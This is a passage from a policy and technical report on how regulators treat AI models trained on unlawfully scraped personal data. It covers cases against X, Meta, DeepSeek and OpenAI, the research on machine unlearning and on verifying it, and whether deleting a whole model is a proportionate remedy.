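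The case ended that September, when X made its undertaking permanent. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that X also deleted the data it had processed, which would make this one of the few cases in which a developer gave up a training dataset. However, the undertaking is not known to have affected any Grok model already trained on the posts.

According to Pinsent Masons, X's promise covers all future training of Grok on EU users' data, but the Data Protection Commission (DPC) mentioned only posts processed during a three-month period when it announced the suspension. The DPC's narrower version seems more likely to be right, because in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It does not appear to have published a result. A separate inquiry from February 2026 concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok,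 not the training data.

Switzerland's data protection commissioner, the FDPIC, closed its own preliminary investigation after deciding that X's opt-out was enough. X named a Swiss representative during the investigation, while Clearview never named one for the EU.

In November 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed that it had suspended the training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report. On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) called such training a serious intrusion that breaks the GDPR. These companies had not yet used the messages, so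 there was nothing to remove from a model. X had already trained on some of Grok Bot's data, and neither X nor the DPC is known to have said what will happen to the models involved.

### Meta's posts

Meta planned to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024, but paused in June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead. The DPC had obtained clearer notices and an easier objection form, and did not stop the training. A German consumer group then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

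The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not have reached the same goal by less intrusive means, such as synthetic data. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers and let users object before training began, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The judgment is final only for the urgent proceedings, and the parties can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

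The safeguards are weakest for people who appear in other people's posts. If the running club puts its race report on a public Facebook page, the runner cannot make that post private, and she may not have an account. The court recognised that some people could not object, but thought the intrusion was slight enough for Meta's interests to prevail, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

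If the report mentioned her illness, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data might help her. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought the ban would apply only once she asked for the information to be removed, though they were not entirely sure. Like the narrow orders against Clearview, this rule would protect only people who know that a company has their data. Her request might also come after training, when Meta can leave the report out of its next model but can't easily remove it from the current one.

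Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, briefly went further. On 2 July 2024 it suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed training on personal data, and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of noncompliance. Meta switched off some AI features in Brazil while it negotiated with the ANPD. On 30 August the ANPD let training resume under a plan that required Meta to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out children's data for the time being. The suspension covered future training and did not affect Meta's existing models.

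### DeepSeek gives two different answers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. The Italian authority asked what personal data it collected and whether it had scraped any for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, much as Clearview had. On 30 January the authority banned it from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

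The ban did not cover the model itself. DeepSeek had published its weights for anyone to download, so Italian companies could run copies without sending data to China.

South Korea's privacy commission also raised concerns. DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to local law, appointed a Korean agent, and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The commission found that the company had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without consent, and recommended that it have the prompts destroyed. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek added an opt-out from training.

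Less than a month before the suspension, the same commission had ordered Alipay to destroy its credit-scoring model. It did not order DeepSeek to destroy a model. One likely reason is that Alipay's model was built with unlawfully transferred data, whereas the Korean findings against DeepSeek were mostly about its app.

### Canada asks OpenAI to "untrain"

The most detailed investigation of scraping for a foundation model is *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada with the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. More than 99% of the text for the first stage of their training came from the public web. OpenAI had removed some kinds of site, but not social media or sites for children.

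All four regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much data and lacked valid consent. OpenAI cited the Alberta judgment in Clearview's favour, in which the judge said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts. The regulators answered that people knew about search engines, but someone who wrote a forum post ten years ago could not have expected it to be used to train a chatbot. Often, the person described in a post had not written it.

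Canadian privacy regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain its models" so that they no longer used Canadians' unlawfully collected information, or show why this was impossible. They also recommended that OpenAI keep that information out of new models. The company said it could not reverse the training, partly because it has no record of which data changed which weights.

OpenAI instead mostly offers output suppression. If someone asks for deletion, OpenAI can put their name or other verified details on a block list, which filters those details from prompts and answers and keeps them out of later training. OpenAI must first be able to tell that the information is about that person alone, typically from an email address or phone number. If the runner has a common name and the race report gives neither, OpenAI would tell her only whether the name appears in its training data.

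OpenAI disagreed with the findings but said it had retired both models. It had also trained the current models with a tool that masks private people's names and contact details. Retiring a model takes it out of service but does not by itself destroy its weights, and the regulators did not require OpenAI to destroy them. OpenAI still keeps the raw, unfiltered web data. It refused to let the regulators examine its systems, so they could not check how well its safeguards worked and had to rely on its own test results.

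The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, reasoning that people now know more about AI and that masking greatly reduces the risk. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved, because their laws define consent more strictly and OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" it for the scraped data. Quebec found the consent and retention issues unresolved.

British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, as they did against Clearview, but in the OpenAI case they only joined the recommendations. If no scraper can get the consent their laws demand, that would logically lead to an order against every model built from scraped text. The two regulators avoided this by declining to judge the models that came after GPT-4. Quebec's commission has left open the possibility of an order. OpenAI had until early November 2026 to carry out the last of its commitments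 and must send quarterly reports until it has met them all. The regulators do not appear to have announced that it has done so.

| Authority and developer | Main remedy | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI, 2023–26 | Block for about a month, then a €15 million fine that a court annulled | None |
| Ireland, X, 2024 | Pause, permanent undertaking and reported deletion of a dataset | None known; inquiry open |
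| Ireland, Meta, 2024–25 | Pause, then training with an opt-out | None |
| Cologne court, Meta, 2025 | Refused an injunction | None |
| Brazil, Meta, 2024 | Pause of about two months, then training with an opt-out | None |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Block | None |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Pause in downloads, opt-out and recommended deletion of transferred prompts | None |
| Canada, OpenAI, 2026 | Recommendation to "untrain"; OpenAI masks training data and suppresses outputs | OpenAI retired two models |
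| Ireland, X's Grok Bot, 2026 | Pause | None known |

### Why these companies negotiated

OpenAI's legal position in Canada partly resembled Clearview's. It argued that the regulators had no authority over anything it did before ChatGPT's launch, since it had no office or staff in the country. But by January 2024 it had several million monthly users there and several hundred thousand paying subscribers. Clearview left Canada during the regulators' investigation and lost little, because its main customers are American agencies, whereas OpenAI would have had to give up a large market to leave.

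X and Meta run their European businesses through Irish companies, so a judge in Dublin can give them orders and punish them if they disobey. That threat seems to matter more than fines, at least in the short run. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first. The application to the High Court got X to stop using the posts before there was any fine.

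Regulators can have leverage over a developer that has no local office. DeepSeek had no office in Italy or South Korea, but it reached the public through app stores, which Apple and Google control and regulators can influence. Clearview sells directly to police forces, so app stores cannot cut off access to its product.

European regulators also demanded much more of Clearview, telling it to stop scraping their residents' data and erase what it had. Meta only had to add a form and a notice, after which it could use most of the posts it wanted. Clearview might have negotiated too if offered the same terms, so its refusal can't be attributed to geography alone. The developers' cooperation is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order to delete a model.

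### Copyright courts

Copyright holders have asked for more. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and in a pending case the New York Times has asked one to destroy OpenAI's models and training sets that contain its articles. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026, required the company to destroy the book files it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but not its models. In Germany, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counts as copying, so filtering outputs may not be enough to comply with its injunction. It did not order OpenAI to destroy the models, and its judgment was open to appeal. Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with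 the Hamburg data protection authority's view that weights contain no personal data, although models memorise a famous song much more easily than a race report. But in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures for AI training (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (largely foundation models). Under Article 93 it can request that a developer comply with those rules, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

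This power applies to the model itself, so it can be used without first settling whether the weights contain personal data. But it is poorly suited to unlawful scraping, because the Act leaves the lawfulness of processing personal data to the GDPR. The Act requires developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and a developer could do all of this with a model trained on unlawfully scraped race reports. The Commission could step in if the summary were missing or misleading, or if the model posed a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to things like public safety or fundamental rights.

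Withdrawal stops a developer from supplying a model in the EU, and recall aims to take back or disable copies already in use there. Neither requires the developer to erase the weights, which it could keep using elsewhere. If it has published the weights, it has no practical way to recall copies that people have downloaded.

The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" before it makes a request under Article 93. It can turn a developer's promises about systemic risk into binding commitments, which would make them easier to enforce than OpenAI's commitments in Canada. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any such request. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

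## Can unlearning remove unlawfully collected data from a model?

Canada's privacy regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" two models, a request for machine unlearning. OpenAI replied that it could not reverse the training, and the research mostly supports that claim. Engineers can remove data completely from a model if they planned for it before training. They can also make a trained language model stop repeating particular facts, though the facts often come back. No published method appears able to remove a whole country's data from a trained foundation model without retraining it.

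### What counts as removal

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the program starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A definition of unlearning therefore has to compare the range of models a company might end up with. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) count data as unlearned only if training on it and then removing it gives the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as never using it. Retraining from the start without the data automatically meets this standard, which is called exact unlearning.

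Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. The usual formula comes from differential privacy:

P(unlearned model is in *T*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(retrained model is in *T*) + *δ*

The same must hold with the two models swapped. *T* can be any group of models, such as all those that give the runner's correct finishing time when asked. Suppose *ε* is 0.1, so *e*^*ε* is about 1.105, and *δ* is one in a million. If a retrained model would have a 20% chance of giving the correct time, perhaps by guessing, an unlearned model may have at most a 22.1% chance. *δ* allows for rare failures, and setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

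A company that could prove this inequality would have a strong answer to a regulator. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have proved such bounds almost entirely for older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and that the proofs do not carry over easily to generative models. The standard is also hard to test because it compares the model with a retrained one, which the company was trying to avoid building. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls this an "unverifiable counterfactual".

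### Splitting the data before training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a way to do exact unlearning with less computation. The company divides its training data into shards, say 20, and puts each record in only one. It trains a separate model on each shard in isolation. It adds each shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. To answer a question, it combines the predictions of all 20 models by voting or averaging.

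If the runner asks for her race report to be deleted, the company finds the shard and slice that contain it, goes back to the copy of the model saved just before that slice, and retrains that model without the report. The other 19 models never processed the report, so one deletion takes at most 5% of the computation of a full retraining. Slicing cuts the expected computation by up to another third.

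The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With *S* shards, a deletion misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*. If *k* deletions fall at random, they all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*, so the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*

With 20 shards and 100 deletions this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

| Scattered deletions | Share of 20 shards affected | Share of 1,000 shards affected |
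|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically all | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically all | practically all |

Using more shards speeds up deletion but leaves each model less data to learn from. Even on simple tasks, going beyond 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues removed eight records from a shopping dataset 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 images from a house-number dataset 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster, and the model's top five guesses missed the right answer in about 19 more cases per hundred.

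In a related test, starting from a model already trained on public data eliminated most of that loss. This would not help a company asked to remove scraped data, since the public data is what people want removed.

Bourtoule and colleagues expected sharding to save a useful amount of retraining in practice because Google's experience suggested that people ask for about one record in a million to be deleted. But the amount of retraining depends on the number of requests per shard, and in their tests the savings ended at about three. For a foundation model trained on ten billion documents, one in a million is 10,000 deletions. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, so a popular chatbot could receive 10,000 deletion requests within weeks.

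Sharding helps far less when a deletion order covers a whole population. Suppose 1% of the 70 million images in Clearview's 2022 training collection showed people in France. Deleting those 700,000 images would remove about 35,000 from each of 20 shards. Clearview would have to retrain every model on the remaining 99% of the images, so sharding would save almost no computation.

A company can avoid this if it knows in advance who is likely to request deletion. In a simulation with three imaginary countries, Bourtoule and colleagues put the records most likely to be withdrawn into a few small shards, which reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A company that expected a French order could put the records of everyone in France into a single shard, then discard the model trained on it when the order came. But it would need to know where people live before training,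 and Clearview says it does not know this.

SISA also makes a product more expensive to run, because every query goes to 20 models. In a face search engine, each of the 20 networks would compute its own templates, so after retraining just one, the company would have to run it over 70 billion photographs again. A company cannot apply SISA to a model it has already trained without it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, which nobody can now divide because Meta did not train it in separable parts.

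### Adjusting a finished language model

Researchers have therefore tried to adjust a trained model's weights directly. They start with a forget set, which contains the text or facts to remove, and usually a retain set, a sample of material the model should still handle well.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set:

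*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *η* ∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*_forget)

This formula differs from the ordinary training formula only in its plus sign. Repeating these steps often enough makes the model bad at predicting the race report, and soon at everything else. Developers usually add a second term that penalises changes in how the model handles the retain set.

Preference-style methods adapt the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people prefer. One version trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the true answer. Another, negative preference optimisation, treats the true answer as a bad example and trains the model against it, more weakly as the answer becomes less likely, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

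A third group of methods edits the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as text passes through. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one called circuit breaking, which adds small trained adjustments at several layers. These leave the lists for harmless text as they were and change the lists for unwanted text until their cosine similarity to the originals is about zero, so that the model can no longer process that text as it learned to.

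Bogen and colleagues class this kind of adjustment as output suppression, even though it changes the weights. It makes some answers less likely but does not guarantee that the information is gone. Tests can partly answer whether it is gone, and they have become harder in the last two years.

### How often the information comes back

The best-known unlearning benchmarks date from 2024. TOFU has questions about invented authors, MUSE uses news articles and books, and WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous science. They mostly test whether a model still gives the answers it was meant to unlearn. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers were still inside the model.

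In one study, researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two language models with seven to eight billion weights until they had memorized every detail. The researchers then applied five unlearning methods, based on gradient ascent or preferences, to one detail about each of a few people. The methods often seemed to work when the researchers asked ordinary questions. One form of gradient ascent scored 100% on forgetting postcodes.

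Next they acted as an auditor who has full access to the weights, knows what a postcode looks like and examines the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. They recovered nearly 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes, scored character by character, so the training had hidden the right answers without erasing them. A model trained to say "I don't know" seemed to have forgotten 82% of the birth years, but under the audit the figure fell to 3%. Negative preference optimisation held up better, though traces of the data remained. The same audit got nothing useful from a model that Hu and colleagues had trained without the details.

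The postcode test covered only five people, and the models had learned the details in a deliberate final round of training, which is not how a chatbot picks up facts from the web. But the conditions favoured unlearning, since the researchers knew exactly what to remove and where it had come from. A regulator would ask for the removal of thousands or millions of people's data, much of which the developer would struggle to find. Unlearning settings that resisted the audit also tended to make the models worse at other things.

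Compressing a model can accidentally undo unlearning. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1, for example, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that on MUSE, most unlearning methods got worse after compression to 4 bits per weight, while 8-bit compression, which rounds less, did much less harm. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent survived compression, but it had badly damaged the model.

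Newer methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026), which edits a model's internal representations, showed no consistent return of the removed knowledge after 4-bit compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method whose results after 4-bit compression stayed close to those of the uncompressed model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports more mixed results. After compression, its method forgot slightly more on books, but on news articles the score for remaining knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

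Compression seems to matter less for personal details. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the private information in their tests. Results also depend on the measure used. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, and on several common measures, many models' scores changed after compression alone. If a company reports a single score from an uncompressed model, that is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked.

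Unlearning usually does not survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed attempts to make removal or other safeguards permanent and concluded that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undid them. Anyone who holds the weights can do that much training with little compute.

The EDPB's test counts only means of extraction that are reasonably likely to be used, so the legal effect of these results depends on who has the weights. The audit by Hu and colleagues required access that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. A developer that keeps its weights private could therefore argue that approximate unlearning, if combined with filters and tested thoroughly, is enough when the data concerns only a few named people. That argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download.

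### What the law is asking for

A developer can succeed at one kind of unlearning and still fail to do what the law requires. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing training data, suppressing outputs that resemble it, and controlling what a model can infer about people. They think policymakers and researchers often treat these as the same thing.

An erasure request under Article 17 of the GDPR, or an order to delete unlawfully collected data, is closest to a demand for removal. If the runner objects that a company used her race report without a lawful basis, filtering the chatbot's answers does not address her objection, but retraining without the report does, as does SISA. It is still disputed whether Article 17 applies to a model's weights at all, as the disagreement between the Hamburg authority and the EDPB showed. Even if the law were clear, it would be hard to decide what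 to remove. A request to delete someone's pictures might or might not cover family photographs or a crowd scene with her at the back.

Suppression works like the "right to be forgotten" in search engines. The EU's Court of Justice, in its 2019 ruling on Google's links, did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. If the runner's complaint is that a chatbot tells strangers about her illness, suppression gives her most of what she wants, and retraining might not. A retrained model will still discuss her illness if someone types in the details or if it finds the club's page through a web search.

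Inference is the hardest to control, because the model needs no training data about the person. A model trained on thousands of race reports and health forums might correctly guess from the runner's age and recent times that she is ill. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting her own records would not prevent this. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on freely licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's holiday photographs of him. California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. A company that has stored its guess about the runner can delete that record like any other, but if the model is merely capable of guessing, suppression is about the only tool available.

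Bogen and colleagues conclude that regulators should accept reasonable best efforts. That standard is sensible for suppressing outputs, since no filter catches everything. It is too lenient for removal when the data was collected unlawfully from the start, because the company keeps the benefit of the data and the public gets only a model that reveals less of it. What regulators should require in such cases depends on whether the cost of retraining is justified.

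### How would a regulator check?

A regulator cannot tell from a model's weights whether a company has unlearned a particular record. Each training step changes the weights by the average of the adjustments computed from the examples in a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed on standard models and datasets that replacing the batches containing a record can still lead to practically the same weights. A company could therefore keep its model unchanged and produce a plausible training log in which the record never appears.

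If the same weights could have come from other data, the model may hold nothing specific to the runner, and she may have lost nothing. That matters to whether the model contains her personal data, but it doesn't answer an order based on how the company built the model, such as Everalbum's. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a company can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, and that somebody outside the company has to check that it did.

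Asking the model questions is no better. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked unlearning in two ways on image recognition models, including a model that identifies faces. One fake changed only the model's last layer. The other left the model alone and substituted a different answer whenever a query matched a record on the deletion list. Checks that relied on the model's answers accepted the fakes about 97% of the time. A regulator that tested a chatbot by typing in the runner's name would have the same problem, since a block list gives the same result as real removal.

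Zhou and colleagues had more success with a test that runs the old and new models on the deleted records and compares how their inner layers respond. Any update changes a model slightly, so the test also runs both models on records the company was allowed to keep, as a control. It was correct in about 95% to 99% of cases and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

This test is promising, but it needs the old model, the new model and the deleted records, all of which a diligent company would want to destroy quickly. A regulator that wanted to use the test would have to take custody of them first. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the model being examined is the one customers use, which a regulator would have to verify. Their main experiments used image classifiers far smaller than a foundation model.

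Good training records would make checking easier. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer hand over a transcript containing the data in order of use, the code, and copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector reruns a few stretches of training and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. Another test, which takes less computing, relies on the fact that a model fits a batch best just after training on it, so a false account of the data used at a given stage tends to be detectable. The protocol fixes the random starting point and the order of the data in advance so that a developer can't choose convenient batches afterwards. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computing used for training.

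Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few records, so their method would not reveal whether a developer had kept one race report. It is better suited to an order that covers a substantial share of the data, such as everything from a particular social network.

Developers will not want to give a regulator their entire training set. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that they file only hashes of the records, which work like the checksums in Clearview's database. In a later dispute, inspectors could use computers that both sides trust to check the records against the hashes, without taking the raw data away. This prevents a company from changing its account of the training data afterwards, provided that it filed the hashes at the time of training.

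*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem, partly because a developer can show an inspector a clean dataset and train on another. Developers also can't create training records once training is over, and OpenAI says it has none linking its data to particular weights, so even a cooperative audit of GPT-4 would have had little evidence to examine. Regulators could still require developers to keep training transcripts for future models, which would cost far less than trying to reconstruct the training data of current ones.

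### Leaving the data out

Filtering data before training avoids most of these difficulties, because a model cannot retain a document that it never processed. To test this with dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on web text after removing documents about topics such as enhancing viruses. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

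The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. They also still lacked knowledge of the forbidden subject after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could resist. They could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, just as a chatbot can read the running club's page.

Personal data is harder to filter. Software can easily find phone numbers and email addresses by their patterns, but a filter has to decide whether "Mia Müller" is a private person, a politician or a character in a novel. O'Brien and colleagues could also tolerate removing too much, and their stricter filter removed more than 8% of documents. A developer that removed every page mentioning a person would have little of the web left. OpenAI compromises by masking private people's details and keeping the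 rest of the page.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open language models, also exclude websites whose robots.txt files disallow AI crawlers. They apply new opt-outs retroactively, removing copies of those sites collected as far back as 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025). This reduced their multilingual text from 47 trillion to 45 trillion tokens, which shows that developers can respect objections and still keep most of their data. However, a site's owner and the people described on the site may want different things.

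Objections are harder to apply to images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that excluding the sites known to object would remove about 2% of one large image collection, whereas keeping only the sites in the developers' robots.txt records would remove about 96%. For most of those images, then, the developers had no record of whether the site objected. Some image collections list only the address of a hosting service, so there is no way to find out. The first approach removes so few images partly because little is known about where they came from.

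A developer that keeps a list of deletion requests and excluded sites can filter that data out each time it trains a new model, which it does regularly anyway. This limits the problem to the current generation of models. Filtering does not change models already in use, and it does not make the original scraping lawful, since a company has to collect a page before it can filter it out.

### Weights that are already public

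Companies that publish their weights lose even this option for the models they have released. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says that once a model is available for download, nobody can withdraw all the copies. The developer can publish an unlearned version, but the old one stays on other people's computers with everything it has memorised. Models that others have tuned from the old version also keep the memorised data.

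Publishing a corrected version of a model might draw attention to the data it was meant to remove. The test by Zhou and colleagues compares a model before and after unlearning to see which records the two versions treat differently. Someone with both versions and a list of names could try the same comparison to work out who had asked for deletion.

Bogen and colleagues note that output filters don't come with a model's weights, so anyone who uses an open model has to build their own. A company in Italy that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek decides for itself whether to block answers about a particular person, and is responsible for that choice under the GDPR.

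An authority can still order a developer to stop distributing the file, and it can ask the large sites that host models to take it down. This would make the old version harder to find, especially for ordinary users. It would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, so a regulator worried about the personal data in an open model has to act before release.

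## When is deleting a whole model a proportionate remedy?

Engineers cannot yet remove a whole population's data from a trained foundation model, so a regulator that finds the training unlawful may have to choose between deleting the model and leaving it mostly intact. The EDPB says deletion must be proportionate but gives no formula. American legal scholars have debated proportionality in the most detail, mainly in relation to copyright lawsuits and FTC settlements.

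### Why a fine may not be enough

The FTC originally reasoned that a company should not profit from breaking the law. Rebecca Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), based the agency's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation", so she accepted some limit on the remedy from the start.

Deleting only the data leaves the company with most of what it wanted, since it usually collects data to build something. The harm can also continue. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *The Deletion Remedy* that a model trained on private information can keep making guesses about the health or sexual orientation of people who were never in the training data.

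In theory, a large enough fine could deter companies just as well as deletion. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by scraping data instead of licensing them, and has a one in five chance of being caught. Scraping is profitable unless the fine exceeds $500 million. Actual fines have been far smaller. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, though a court later annulled the fine. Anthropic, a rival developer, spends about that much on computing in four hours, going by the figure of nearly $10 billion a quarter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Wilf-Townsend adds that a fine for collecting data does not stop a company from using the model afterwards.

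Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, measure the unlawful gain as the licensing and curation costs the developer avoided plus the head start it gained over competitors. Deleting the source files after the product ships removes neither. They argue that if this is the only penalty, breaking the law becomes a sensible business strategy.

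Their paper is mostly about copyright, and it assumes that training without permission is infringement, which courts have not settled. The head start argument also supports a milder remedy than deletion. It comes from American trade secret law, where courts have issued injunctions to cancel the advantage a company gained from someone else's secrets. A judge could likewise ban sales of a model for as long as lawful data collection would have taken.

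### When deletion takes more than the gain

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's usual wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawfully used document is enough to require deletion of a whole model. The name "disgorgement" suggests a more limited remedy, because under American law a wrongdoer normally gives up only the net profit from the wrong, and the claimant must offer a reasonable estimate of that profit.

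He worries most about private lawsuits. A regulator might save deletion for serious cases, but anyone with a small claim could use the threat of deletion to extract a settlement based on the model's value instead of the harm they suffered. He thinks the FTC's orders so far were reasonable, since the models seem to have gotten much of their value from the unlawful data.

He therefore proposes that a court first estimate roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If not, the court should ask whether the company knew it was breaking the law, whether deletion would hurt the company much more than the model hurts the claimant, and whether a narrower order would work. It should also consider the effects on the public, including businesses that rely on the model.

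He draws an analogy to disputes over buildings that cross a property line. Courts often let such a building stand if it takes up little of the neighbour's land, would be expensive to move and was built there by honest mistake, but the builder has to pay for the land. Courts are less lenient with builders who knew about the boundary.

By this standard Clearview is an easy case, since it kept collecting photographs after the big platforms told it to stop. A developer that bought a dataset whose seller vouched for it is at the other extreme. Most foundation model developers fall in between, because they knew that nobody had consented but thought the law allowed the scraping. Wilf-Townsend counts legal uncertainty in a company's favour, but that excuse gets weaker with each ruling against scraping.

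Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for the legal site Jotwell, objected that measuring the data's contribution could undo one of deletion's main benefits, which is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation. Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate is often enough. A court doesn't need an exact figure to see that one John Irving novel accounts for little of GPT-4's value. Rough estimates work for extreme cases, but the outcome of cases in the middle may depend on who has to prove the share. A regulator could reasonably put that burden on the company, which has the training records, and presume that the unlawful share is large if the company kept no records.

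Lee (2025) distinguishes two kinds of model deletion in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. Data-based deletion targets a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Use-based deletion targets a model whose use harms people, whatever its origin, and so works more like a product recall. Lee argues that regulators often apply the wrong kind. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC used data-based deletion, but the main wrong was how the pharmacy used face recognition. For instance, it put the system mostly in areas where white residents were not the largest group. Rite Aid did not develop models as a business, so the deletion order had little effect on it. The five-year ban on using the technology was a much better fit.

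Lee also argues that deletion often hurts the wrong people. If a data supplier broke the law and deceived the developer, the developer loses its model while the supplier loses nothing. Customers who built products on the model suffer too. Against the first point, developers who risk nothing have little reason to ask where their data came from. The point about customers is harder to answer for a foundation model, because thousands of unrelated products may depend on it, than for a face search engine, whose customers are themselves using the unlawful data.

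Kaminski thinks both authors underplay the fact that the FTC lost some of its power to recover money in 2021. It used model deletion more often after that, and its commissioners may have been turning to deletion as a substitute. If so, the argument for deletion is weaker in Europe, where regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, provided that they can collect the money.

### How much of the value came from unlawful data?

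Suppose a product is worth *V* and a share *s* of that value comes from unlawful data. The company's unlawful gain is *sV*, but deletion costs it the whole of *V*. Deletion therefore takes

*V* / (*sV*) = 1/*s*

times the gain. If *s* is 100%, the two are equal. If *s* is 1%, deletion takes a hundred times too much by this measure.

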